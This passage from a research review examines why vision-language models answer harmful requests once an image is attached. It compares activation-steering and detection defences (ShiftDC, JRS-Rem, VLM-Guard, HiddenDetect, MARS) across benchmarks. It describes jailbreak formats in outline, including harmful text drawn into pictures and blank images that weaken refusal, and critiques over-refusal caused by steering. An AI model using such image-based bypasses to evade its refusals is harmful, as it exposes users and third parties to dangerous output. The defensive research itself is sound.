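| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.2 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 35.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 30.1 | 35.2 | 60.5 | 32.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 52.7 | 42.5 | 48.0 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 72.0 | 43.3 |
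| ShareGPT4V 7B | 46.6 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 69.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 49.2 | 43.7 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 49.0 | 74.4 | 45.4 |

ShiftDC had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison. Its averages look high because they include the five political and advice scenarios, where models rarely refuse even text requests, so restoring text refusal changes little. With drawn words, LLaVA-1.5 still gave unsafe answers to 95% to 98% of the legal, financial, health and government questions after the correction. In the eight scenarios with clear harm, the correction cut LLaVA-1.5's average attack success rate with drawn words from about 53% to 10%.

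FigStep is a benchmark of 520 images that show harmful instructions as the headings of lists for the model to fill in. On this benchmark, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%, and captioning reduced it to 9.7%.

ShiftDC's clearest advantage over captioning was in general ability. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.5 without any defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with captions only. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ECSO, which captions only suspicious images and so loses less detail than captioning every image. ShiftDC's largest loss on MM-Vet was 1.2 points, for Qwen-VL. ShiftDC raised LLaVA-1.5's average time per answer on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, mainly because the model has to write a caption first.

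The researchers also checked for false alarms by asking each model whether harmless benchmark requests were harmful. The rate of wrong "yes" answers rose by at most 1.6 points. This is expected from the formula, since a harmless caption resets the safety coordinate to a harmless value. But the benchmarks contained ordinary image questions. Harmless requests with alarming captions, such as a question about cleaning a hunting rifle, would have been a harder test.

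All attack success rates in this study depend on a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "However", "avoid", "responsible" and "In fact", so a fraud guide that explained how to avoid detection would count as a refusal. Harmless answers that contain none of the phrases count as successful attacks.

### Ordinary pictures and drawn words

Generated pictures lowered attack success in three of the five models Zou and colleagues tested, although their paper reports a slight increase. LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 49.2% of the typed questions and 45.4% of the questions with a generated picture. The rate also fell by 4.7 points for MiniGPT-4 and 3.3 points for ShareGPT4V, but rose by 2.6 points for LLaVA-1.6. The reported rise of 0.1 points for Qwen-VL can't be used, because the model's text-only rates are identical to LLaVA-1.5's in all 13 scenarios, almost certainly due to a copying error.

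These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Zou and colleagues repeat the claim that images move activations in a "safer" direction and lead models to overestimate the safety of harmful inputs. If that is right, why would adding a picture make three models safer?

Zou and colleagues define the shift as the difference between an image and its caption, so the fair baseline is the caption, not the typed question. Compared with captions, generated pictures raised attack success in all five models, by 2 to 6 points. Models evidently gave unsafe answers more readily to the original questions than to the rewritten questions with captions. In LLaVA-1.5, the drop relative to typed questions also depends heavily on the scenario. With a picture, the rate fell from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware and from 34.9% to 20.0% for physical harm, but rose from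 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity. In MM-SafetyBench's own tests of LLaVA-1.5, the rate for typed malware questions was less than half of that 59.6%, and generated pictures caused a small overall rise. Whether a picture raises or lowers attack success therefore depends on the text baseline and the judging method.

This objection weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it. Words drawn in the picture raised attack success by 23 to 27 points over captions, several times the effect of generated pictures. Zou and colleagues attribute the shift to the image format rather than to what a particular image shows, because blank images also produce it. A shift caused by the format alone should be about as large for a generated picture as for a picture of words.

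The claim could still hold if both kinds of image weaken the model's refusal equally, but a picture of an object leaves the request vague while drawn words state it explicitly. The model would then give more harmful answers to the drawn words because it could identify what the user wants. This would also fit Liu and colleagues' results, where the harmful request was fully typed out and a blank image was enough to produce unsafe answers. But the ambiguity of the pictures would then explain much of what Zou and colleagues attribute to the shift.

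The difference between the two kinds of image also affects the strongest evidence, the cosines of 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers sorted requests by whether the attack succeeded and pooled the three image types. Attacks with drawn words succeed far more often, so the successful and failed groups contain different mixtures of images. If the analysed requests behaved like LLaVA-1.5's test questions in the same scenarios, about 86% of the successful attacks would have used images containing words, and nearly half of the failed ones would have used generated pictures without words. The higher cosine among successful attacks might then partly reflect how drawn words change the activations, whether or not that change causes the unsafe answer. Comparing the cosines of successful and failed attacks within each image type would settle this.

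ShiftDC's success is better evidence for a causal role, because changing only the component along s restores refusal. But the component it inserts comes from a text that describes the harm, and its attack success rates in the table are within 6 points of those for captions alone. Both results could mean that the model refuses once it receives a signal that the content is harmful, regardless of what the image did. Resetting the safety coordinate to the same value for every input would distinguish this explanation from a causal role, although it would also make the model refuse harmless requests.

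### What moves along the direction?

The shift towards "safe" also doesn't occur in every model. D'Incà and colleagues found the opposite sign in Gemma 3, where even harmless image inputs lean towards the refusal direction. That fits models such as Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused more often with any image attached in tests by Li and colleagues. The shift towards "safe" suits models such as LLaVA-1.5 or Pixtral 12B as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured a large rise in attack success on Pixtral with a blank canvas, though nobody has published the cosine for that model.

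Even in LLaVA-1.5, movement along s doesn't necessarily mean that the model considers the request safe. The language model refuses most harmful text, so s mixes a signal for harm with a signal for refusing. Zou and colleagues tested a different defence, AdaShield, which adds a prompt telling the model to examine the image and the request carefully before answering. At most layers, this prompt moved both harmful and harmless requests towards the "unsafe" end of s. A warning doesn't make a harmless request more harmful, so at least part of s seems to track how ready the model is to refuse.

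Another of their tests favours the original reading. They asked each model whether a request was harmful, unsafe and unethical. Before the correction, the models were much less accurate on image inputs than on text, and ShiftDC raised their accuracy on images to about the same level as on text. In MM-SafetyBench, however, the typed request is harmless by itself, so a model that answered "no" might have judged the words correctly and ignored the picture. A cleaner test would ask the same question about harmful typed requests with a blank image attached. Wei and colleagues argue that the models recognise the harm in such cases, but that the image moves them into a separate state in which they answer anyway.

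## Does the model recognise the harm and still fail to refuse?

If the harmful words stay in the typed request, LLaVA-1.5 and similar models probably still register them, and an attached image mainly weakens the link between registering them and refusing. Wei and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, which they call the recognise-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis. They show fairly convincingly that an image shifts the model's representation of a request along a direction that controls refusal. Their evidence that the model recognises the harm is weaker, because harmful wording alone could explain much of it.

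The hypothesis is a reply to Zou and colleagues, who hold that the image makes a harmful request look safe to the model. Wei and colleagues object that most of the evidence comes from requests that move the harm from the text to the picture, where the change in wording could itself explain the harmful answers. They instead keep the harmful sentence, such as "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices", and add a picture.

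### Three groups of activations

The researchers' harmful set contained 7,290 inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench. Each typed request appeared with a generated picture, with a picture of the harmful keywords, and with the two combined. The harmless set was 3,000 questions from LLaVA's training data. The researchers ran both sets through LLaVA-1.5 7B, ShareGPT4V 7B and InternVL-Chat 19B and recorded the last-token activation at every layer. They split the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered.

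They first plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, the first direction separated the harmless inputs from all the harmful ones, and the second separated refused requests from answered ones. In the full activation space, the answered harmful requests clustered tightly around their average, and the other two groups were much further from it. Linear probes trained to tell the three groups apart made almost no errors in the middle and deep layers.

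The harmful requests that the model answers form a group of their own. If the image had made them look harmless, they should lie among the harmless inputs. Wei and colleagues infer that the model enters a separate state, in which it recognises that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it.

Wei and colleagues also searched the harmful answers for a list of warning phrases and found them in a substantial share, even when the harmful content was only in the picture. In one example, the model lists six steps for hacking a device and then adds that hacking is illegal. But the list includes general phrases such as "it is essential to" and "please note that" alongside "illegal" and "unethical". The hacking answer uses "it is essential to" when it advises the user to cover their tracks. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless questions would show how many of them are habit.

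A warning at the end of an answer is also weak evidence that the model recognised the harm when it generated its first word, since the warning could be a response to the hacking instructions already in the answer. The phishing request in Zhang and colleagues' blank-canvas test is evidence against such early recognition, since LLaVA-1.5 dropped its opening warning once the canvas was attached.

### The shift from refusing to answering

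To measure what the image does, Wei and colleagues define a direction that runs from refused to answered harmful requests. At each layer,

d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖

where each μ is the mean last-token activation of 50 harmful HADES inputs. They kept only inputs on which the phrase list and both judge models agreed. This is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, computed from harmful requests alone. Because both groups are harmful, much of the signal for harm should cancel out, unlike in a text safety direction.

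Let h(x) be the activation with the image and h(x′) the activation for the same prompt without it. The component of the image-induced shift along d, which Wei and colleagues call the jailbreak-related shift, is

s = (h(x) − h(x′)) · d

Dividing s by the length of the whole shift gives a cosine similarity, s̃. This was typically above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones, so the researchers set a threshold of 0.2. Their correction, JRS-Rem, acts on the last-token activation while the model produces its first word. At every layer where s̃ exceeds 0.2, it replaces h(x) with

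ĥ = h(x) − s d

Suppose d = (0.8, 0.6), and a request's activation is (1, 3) alone and (5, 0) with a picture. The shift is (4, −3), with a length of 5. Its component along d is 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.4, and s̃ is 1.4/5 = 0.28, so the correction applies. The result is (5, 0) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.88, −0.84). Its projection onto d is 2.6, the same as without the picture. A shift of (4, −4) would have an s̃ of only 0.14, so JRS-Rem would not correct it.

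JRS-Rem thus resets one coordinate to its text-only value, much as ShiftDC resets the safety coordinate to its value with a caption. JRS-Rem uses the same prompt without the image as its reference, so the shift contains only the effect of adding the image. A caption also adds a description that may itself prompt a refusal. JRS-Rem needs no caption, but it does need two extra passes through the model.

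The drawback appears when the harm is only in the picture. The reference is then a harmless sentence such as "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", and resetting a coordinate to its value for that sentence gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. In LLaVA-1.5, the correction worked less well in this case, cutting attack success on HADES from 67.0% to 35.3%, compared with a drop from 84.9% to 12.4% when the harm was typed. In the other two models, it brought the rate below 10% even with the harm in the picture. This may be because a model asked about "this activity" without an image tends to apologise that it can't tell which activity is meant, so its activation would already lean towards refusing for a reason unrelated to harm.

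When Wei and colleagues removed the component along d, LLaVA-1.5 gave fewer harmful answers. When they added it to requests the model had refused, the model answered most of them. Random directions of the same size had little effect.

The direction doesn't seem to depend on a particular topic or dataset. Nine versions of it for LLaVA-1.5, computed from three benchmarks with three kinds of picture each, all had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7 at layer 19. A direction computed from a single HADES category, such as animal abuse, protected the model against the other four categories about as well as the general direction did.

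Even a blank image weakens refusal in LLaVA-1.5, but a relevant picture weakens it further. Wei and colleagues added noise to the HADES pictures at four strengths, from mild to complete. Clearer harmful pictures produced larger shifts along d and higher attack success rates. Among five pictures for the same request, those that matched its words more closely also produced larger shifts and more harmful answers.

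### What the separation can prove

Much of the separation between refused and answered requests would appear whether or not the model recognised the harm. By the late layers, the last-token activation has to differ between a request whose response will start with "I'm sorry" and one whose response will start with "To hack". Layer 19 is some way before the output, but refusal of text has normally begun by then, so its activations may already reflect the outcome.

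The same problem affects the larger shift in answered requests. Because d is defined to point from refused activations to answered ones, an answered request tends to lie further along it. Its shift is then also larger, unless the text-only version of that request was equally far along. The interventions don't have this weakness, so they are better evidence that the direction is causal. They show that it controls refusal, but not what the model knows about the request.

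The claim about recognition therefore depends on the other separation, between harmless and harmful inputs. But the harmless inputs are questions about photographs, while the harmful ones are instructions from safety benchmarks, often with words drawn in the picture. A probe could separate the two sets using any of these differences rather than harm.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect malicious prompts in text models had learned phrasing and alarming words far more than harm. The researchers trained the probes on last-layer activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on prompts from the training datasets, but the probes classified no more than 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, which was not used in training, as malicious. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt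 with harmless content and kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

Wei and colleagues deliberately kept harmful wording in their requests. Their result shows that this wording still registers at layer 19 with a picture attached, but not whether the model also treats the request as harmful. Testing similarly worded harmless requests with the same pictures would help establish that. In Zou and colleagues' stricter test, where both groups included drawn words, probes separated the groups far less well, but the harm in that test was also in the picture.

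Research on text models makes the hypothesis plausible. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two in GPT-OSS. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that after the weights models use to write harmful content were removed, the models could still detect and explain harm, and their refusals were largely unaffected. Recognising a harmful request, refusing it and carrying it out can evidently be separated, at least without images.

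### Refusal words in the middle layers

Another way to look for recognition is to check whether something like a refusal forms inside the model even when its answer is harmful. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *HiddenDetect*. They listed words that models use to refuse or warn, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal". At each layer, they used the logit lens to convert the last-token activation into word scores, then measured the cosine similarity between those scores and a vector with a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other. They averaged this similarity separately over a few unsafe and a few safe prompts and subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one. They took the layers most sensitive to harm to be those in the range where this difference exceeds its value at the final layer.

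In LLaVA-1.6 7B, that range was layers 16 to 29. The difference rose in the middle layers and declined towards the end. The researchers' detector adds up this signal over the range and flags a request when the total passes a threshold. On MM-SafetyBench, the detector scored an AUROC of 0.997, meaning a randomly chosen harmful input got a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time (50% would be guessing). On FigStep's images of harmful instructions, it scored 0.846, which fell to 0.502 without layers 16 to 29. The layers also affect behaviour. When the researchers multiplied the layers' weights by 1.2, refusals of harmless requests that contained alarming words rose from 33 to 49.

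If the model recognises harm but fails to refuse, there should be a strong internal signal in requests that it goes on to answer. But the harmless inputs in the image tests came from MM-Vet, a general test of ability, so the detector may partly respond to the format of the attacks. The word list also mixes refusal ("sorry") with harm ("criminal", "deadly"), so a high score doesn't show which of the two the model has registered. The text-only XSTest benchmark is a fairer test because it includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, and the detector's AUROC on it was 0.868. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports detecting attacks with simple statistics on internal activations. As with probes, successful detection doesn't show that the model uses the information.

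In the layer-by-layer curves for LLaVA-1.6, the refusal signal was strong across the layers when the harmful request was direct, with or without a matching picture. When the wording was indirect, the signal was weaker and peaked later, and a generated picture delayed it further. Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra work of turning a picture into something like text, and they report that attacks succeed more often when the peak comes later. However, they compared only a few kinds of request, and indirect wording weakened the signal even without a picture.

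### Recognising harm in a video

The clearest attempt to measure recognition and refusal separately concerns video. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,020 harmful videos, showing each model eight frames per video. They combined harmful and harmless-sounding queries with the video or with no video, and GPT-4o mini sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and other safe answers. The averages over the six models are:

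| Input | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful query alone | 14.2 | 77.0 |
| Harmless-sounding query alone | 12.4 | 41.5 |
| Harmful query and harmful video | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| Harmless-sounding query and harmful video | 48.3 | 14.2 |

In five of the six models, adding the video to an explicitly harmful query raised the rate of harmful answers, as adding an image does in LLaVA-1.5. The harmless-sounding query with the video was worse still. (The 41.5% refusal rate for harmless-sounding queries alone probably consists largely of complaints about a missing video, since the judge saw only the response. That supports the suspicion that a vague prompt without its picture already leans towards an apology.)

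The researchers tested whether the models understood the videos by asking about four visible features, such as whether there was a weapon. The models' average accuracy was 91%. On 300 of the videos, the researchers also checked whether the models could identify the harmful intent, and 1,619 of 1,800 responses (89.9%) at least partly matched the reference. If that rate and the 48.3% rate of harmful answers held for the same videos, then in at least 38% of cases (89.9 + 48.3 − 100) a model would have identified the intent when asked and given a harmful answer anyway. Understanding also did not predict safety across models. InternVL3.5-8B had the highest accuracy on visible features but gave harmful answers to 49% of harmless-sounding queries.

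This is good evidence against the idea that the models can't see the harm. But identifying harm on request differs from noticing it while answering another question. In one example prompt for the visible features, the researchers tell the model that the video comes from a harmful-content benchmark, and a model may need that reminder.

To see whether the videos triggered refusal internally, Zhang, Fu and colleagues computed refusal directions from other text and image benchmarks and kept those from the four layers where they worked best, mostly between layers 19 and 27. They then projected each input's last-token activation onto these directions. In all six models, the harmful video with a harmless-sounding query scored lower than the harmful query alone. In four of them, it scored higher than the harmless-sounding query alone, which the researchers take as a sign that the harmful video had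 some effect.

That comparison doesn't include a harmless video, so it can't rule out that any video raises the score. In InternVL3.5-8B, a harmful query scored 3.7 alone and 30.2 with a video, yet the model refused 83% of the time without the video and 53% with it. The scores therefore can't be compared reliably between inputs with and without a video, and the evidence for a weaker harm signal in video is suggestive at best.

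The researchers also instructed the models to summarise the visual evidence and weigh it before deciding whether to refuse. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 0.8%, which shows that the models can act on what they see. But the result fits both explanations, because the instruction could have prompted the models to recognise the harm just as easily as it could have connected existing recognition to refusal.

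### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two explanations, that the model misses the harm or that it recognises the harm but still fails to refuse, mostly apply to different settings. When the harm is typed, the second is the more natural explanation. When the harm is in the picture, models can fail at either step, and which failure is more common depends on how obvious the harm is. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures and captions that are harmful only in combination. The models read both correctly but failed to recognise the harmful meaning of the combination.

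A model that misunderstands a harmful request may still give a safe answer. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) classified the safe answers that models gave to harmful requests involving several images. For LLaVA-1.5, 46.5% of these answers were misunderstandings and only 1.8% were refusals that named the harm. For GPT-4o, the figures were 5.0% and 13.3%.

The explanations do conflict over typed harmful requests paired with a blank or unrelated image. Zou and colleagues found that a blank image moves the activations for these requests towards "safe", while Wei and colleagues hold that the model still recognises the requests as harmful. Both could be right about the activations if the image changes them only along the refusal part of the text safety direction. The cosine similarity between that direction and d would show how much the two measurements overlap.

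An experiment could settle this by measuring whether the model recognises harm separately from whether it refuses. Researchers would collect typed requests that a model refuses on their own but answers when a blank image is added, and pair each with a harmless request in the same form and with the same image. They would measure recognition by appending Zhao and colleagues' question about whether the request could cause harm, and by reading the harmfulness direction at the last word of the instruction. If the model still recognises the harm, both measures should stay high when the image is added, while refusals fall. If the image makes the request look safer to the model, both measures should fall too. Restoring only the harm signal, and then only the refusal signal, would test which loss causes the harmful answers.

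*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) tests how harm in an image affects a model's own safety verdict. It keeps the prompt fixed, uses pairs of images that differ in one region, and copies activations from one run into the other, layer by layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, with 15 to 25 pairs each, copying activations at the edited region affected the verdict in earlier layers, and copying them at the final position affected it in later layers. Researchers could run the same swaps on requests for help and record whether the model refuses, to see whether the harm affects the verdict but not the refusal, and from which layer on.

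## Do refusal directions taken from text work on images?

Refusal directions taken from text do work on images in the recent open models where researchers have tried them, but usually only after a correction. A direction computed from text requests alone can separate unsafe pictures from safe ones, and pushing activations along it makes a model refuse more of the unsafe ones. Without the correction, pushing can make a model refuse nearly every picture, because the activations of image inputs share a large component along the refusal direction. The main evidence comes from five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

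### VLM-Guard

In *VLM-GUARD*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to use text-derived directions on images, in LLaVA-1.5 7B. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless typed questions in matched pairs, such as how to lead a street gang and how to lead a team. At each layer, they subtracted the last-token activation of the harmless question from that of its harmful partner and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences, rather than averaging the rows to get the usual difference of means. They kept the first m directions as the rows of a matrix V. The part of an activation h that lies along these directions is hVᵀV.

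VLM-Guard removes this part from the last-token activation:

h′ = h − hVᵀV

Then, at selected layers, it strengthens the same part for requests that look harmful:

h* = h + α g hVᵀV

Here α is the strength, and g is 1 if the last-token activation has a positive component along the first direction and 0 otherwise. The formulas don't show how the two steps combine, since hVᵀV would be zero if the model had already removed it. The paper takes its layers from InferAligner, an earlier steering method, but doesn't list them.

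The researchers tested 100 requests of each kind, with LlamaGuard as the judge. The table includes their stronger prompt-based baseline, which tells the model to put harmlessness before helpfulness.

| Attack success on LLaVA-1.5 7B (%) | No defence | Safety prompt | VLM-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed requests | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| The same with a blank image | 34 | 24 | 6 |
| Requests in jailbreak wording | 42 | 19 | 6 |
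| The same with a blank image | 46 | 35 | 7 |
| Requests that need the picture | 72 | 13 | 6 |

VLM-Guard did best in every row, but the picture contains part of the request only in the last row, where a prompt alone achieved most of the gain. The tests contain no harmless requests. The researchers checked that the answers were fluent, but a model that fluently refused everything would pass that check. The results show that a direction taken from text can restore refusal when an image is attached, but not that it separates harmful pictures from harmless ones.

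### Steering before any correction

D'Incà and colleagues tested this by computing a refusal direction at each layer from 100 harmful and 100 ordinary typed instructions. They then asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B to caption pictures from ViSU, a collection of about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. They steered one layer at a time during captioning, using x′ = x + α(x·r̂) r̂ with α = 1, and counted the answers that contained a stock refusal phrase.

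At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, although the refusal direction came only from text. But steering at the layers that produced the most refusals of unsafe pictures could also cause many refusals of safe ones. When steered at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused to caption 96.4% of the safe pictures. Stronger steering increased over-refusal in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, while in Gemma 3 safety had already declined at α = 2.

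This kind of steering amplifies whatever component along r̂ an activation already has, so any activation that starts with a positive one moves further towards refusal. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe pictures both started with a large positive component. The researchers measured how well the direction distinguishes the two groups with a separation score:

Sep = mean cos(h, r̂) over unsafe pictures − mean cos(h, r̂) over safe pictures

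The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models.

### Subtracting the average coloured image

The correction starts with a set of plain images in random colours, which have the format of an image but show nothing. For each layer, D'Incà and colleagues averaged the last-token activations for N such images and subtracted the average from every picture's activation:

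μ_neu = (1/N) Σ h_neu

h_c = h − μ_neu

This step, which they call centring, raised the separation score across the layers in all three models. In Gemma 3, the unsafe pictures moved towards the typed requests the model refuses, and the safe pictures moved towards those it answers.

Suppose that r̂ = (1, 0) and the average for coloured images is (6, 8).

| Picture | Activation | Projection onto r̂ | Cosine | After centring | Projection | Cosine |
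|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | (7, 9) | 7 | 0.61 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Safe | (5, 9) | 5 | 0.49 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.71 |

Centring raises the separation score from 0.13 to 1.41, but the two projections differ by 2 before and after, since both activations move by the same amount. It moves the zero point between the groups and shortens the vectors, which makes the cosines larger, so part of the rise in the score is an arithmetic effect of centring. In this example, the text direction already separated the two pictures, but both were on the same side of zero.

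This supports the idea that a constant offset, rather than missing content, keeps images from triggering refusal learned from text, at least at the last token. The offset can also be estimated from few images. The complete method made Qwen3-VL refuse 77.8% of unsafe pictures with 8 coloured images and 78.5% with 128, and the other models also changed little.

### One-sided steering

The complete method is Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It steers only activations whose centred projection is positive:

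s = max(0, h_c·r̂) r̂

The strength depends on the distance ρ from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for answered typed requests (μ_acc) and one for refused ones (μ_ref):

ρ = min(‖h_c − μ_acc‖, ‖h_c − μ_ref‖)

α = ρ / (‖s‖ + ε)

h̄ = h + α s

The small number ε only prevents division by zero. In the example, suppose the refused average is (4, 5) and the answered average is (−4, 5). The unsafe picture's centred activation, (1, 1), is a distance of 5 from the first and 6.4 from the second, so ρ = 5. Since s = (1, 0), the strength α is also 5, and the activation moves from (7, 9) to (12, 9). The safe picture has a negative centred projection, so its activation stays the same.

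Dividing by the length of s cancels the size of the projection. Even a safe picture with a projection just above zero is therefore pushed the full distance ρ towards refusal, as far as it would be with a much larger projection at the same distance from the averages. The push can also overshoot, because ρ counts differences in every coordinate while the push goes only along r̂. In the example, the unsafe picture ends with a centred projection of 6, past the refused average's 4. D'Incà and colleagues justify ρ as a limit that keeps the activation close to ones the model has seen, but a full step along one direction doesn't guarantee that.

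MARS changes all token positions at one layer, between 22 and 26 depending on the model, and only while the model produces its first token.

### Results on five models

The table shows how often each model refused to caption pictures without steering, with MARS, and with MARS but no centring.

| Refusals (%) | Unsafe: no steering | MARS | No centring | Safe: no steering | MARS | No centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
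| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 97.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

MARS raised refusal of unsafe images by 25 to 68 points. AdaSteer, a steering method made for text-only models, added at most 4.4 points on the same images, so text directions don't automatically work on images.

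Centring mattered most in Molmo2, which refused 99.2% of safe pictures without it. Centring made the two Qwen models refuse fewer safe pictures, but it also lowered their refusal of unsafe ones by 15 and 19 points. In Gemma 3, leaving out centring caused few refusals of safe pictures but reduced accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images, from 26.5% to 17.2%. Steering in the wrong direction can evidently make answers worse without causing refusals.

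Captioning an unsafe picture is usually harmless, so a test on HADES comes closer to a harmful request. D'Incà and colleagues paired its harmful pictures with a neutral request for details of how to perform the activity shown. The five models refused 17% to 65% of these inputs without steering and 59% to 99.5% with MARS. In InternVL3.5, 88.3% of the answers contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard judged only 79.8% of the answers safe, so at least 8% contained a refusal phrase and were still judged unsafe.

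The method also worked on video without using any video data. On harmful videos with harmless-sounding requests, refusal rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 28.8% to about 69% in Molmo2. In InternVL3.5 it rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The trained probe from Wang, Ma and colleagues reached 76.9% on InternVL3.5, so that model's activations may contain a signal that the text direction misses. The test included no harmless videos, so we can't tell how selective the refusals were with either method.

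The clearest side effect was in Qwen3.5, whose accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. The other four models stayed within 0.1 points on both. Qwen3.5 lost about a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU, though D'Incà and colleagues describe the loss as modest over-refusal. It also refused only 0.6% of safe pictures when captioning, the lowest rate of the five, so a low rate of false refusals on photographs doesn't show that a model can still do other tasks. Removing centring or the one-sided rule didn't recover the loss on MMMU-Pro, so neither explains it.

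The method needs a model that refuses some typed requests, but it doesn't need many refusals. LLaVA-1.5 13B refused 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, and a direction based on those 33 raised its refusal from nearly zero by about 28 points on ViSU and 32 on HADES.

### Do images push towards refusal or towards "safe"?

D'Incà and colleagues found that image activations lean towards refusal whatever the images show. Zou and colleagues, who developed ShiftDC, found that images push activations towards "safe". In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) agree with Zou and colleagues on the sign of the shift. They measured how harmless pictures shifted activations in five models at three depths each. In all 15 cases, the shift had a positive cosine similarity, averaging 0.35, with a direction computed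 from refused and answered typed requests. That direction points towards answering, since subtracting it generally raised refusal.

| | Zou and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 |
| Measurement | Activation with the picture minus activation with a caption | Activation with the picture minus activation without it | Activation with the picture, nothing subtracted |
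| Task | Harmful requests | Harmful requests that the model refuses as text | Captioning |
| Images lean towards | "Safe" | Answering | Refusal |

The most important difference is that D'Incà and colleagues didn't subtract a text version, so their cosine includes everything that the picture and the typed words contribute together. The example that introduced the refusal direction shows how both findings can describe the same activation. Its harmful request had the activation (5, 3) alone and (3, 1) with a picture, and r̂ was (0.6, 0.8). The picture lowered the projection from 5.4 to 2.6, which Zou and colleagues would record as a push towards "safe". But (3, 1) still has a cosine of 0.82 with r̂, which D'Incà and colleagues would record as a strong lean towards refusal. Even the typed request for a cake recipe, at (2, 0), has a cosine of 0.6, so a positive cosine doesn't mean that an image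 made refusal more likely. Steering harmless typed requests in the same way, without centring, would show whether the lean is specific to images.

Molmo2's results are good evidence that the lean is not the same as a readiness to refuse. Without steering, Molmo2 refused 0.2% of unsafe pictures, the lowest rate of the five models, but steering along the uncentred activations made it refuse almost everything. That requires nearly every picture to have a positive component.

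Token position probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since all three studies read the last input token. Zou and colleagues use a text safety direction, while D'Incà and colleagues use a refusal direction. This slight difference could matter in LLaVA-1.5, which answers many harmful typed requests.

The task also limits whether an image can make refusal more or less likely. A caption request contains almost nothing to refuse, so an image can hardly make refusal less likely. Yin and colleagues tested only requests that the model had refused as text, so an image could only leave refusal unchanged or weaken it. The effect on behaviour also depended heavily on how they counted refusals. With harmful images attached, the refusal rate was 11% to 32% when they checked responses against a list of phrases, and 81% to 95% when they used a judge model that also recognised softer refusals.

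Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. Discussing Zou and colleagues' result, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect differs between models, because the same blank canvas made Qwen3-VL-8B more cautious and Pixtral 12B less safe. Their results for LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral match the shift towards answering in those models. Their Qwen3-VL results, and the small increase in refusal they found in Gemma 3 12B, fit a lean towards refusal.

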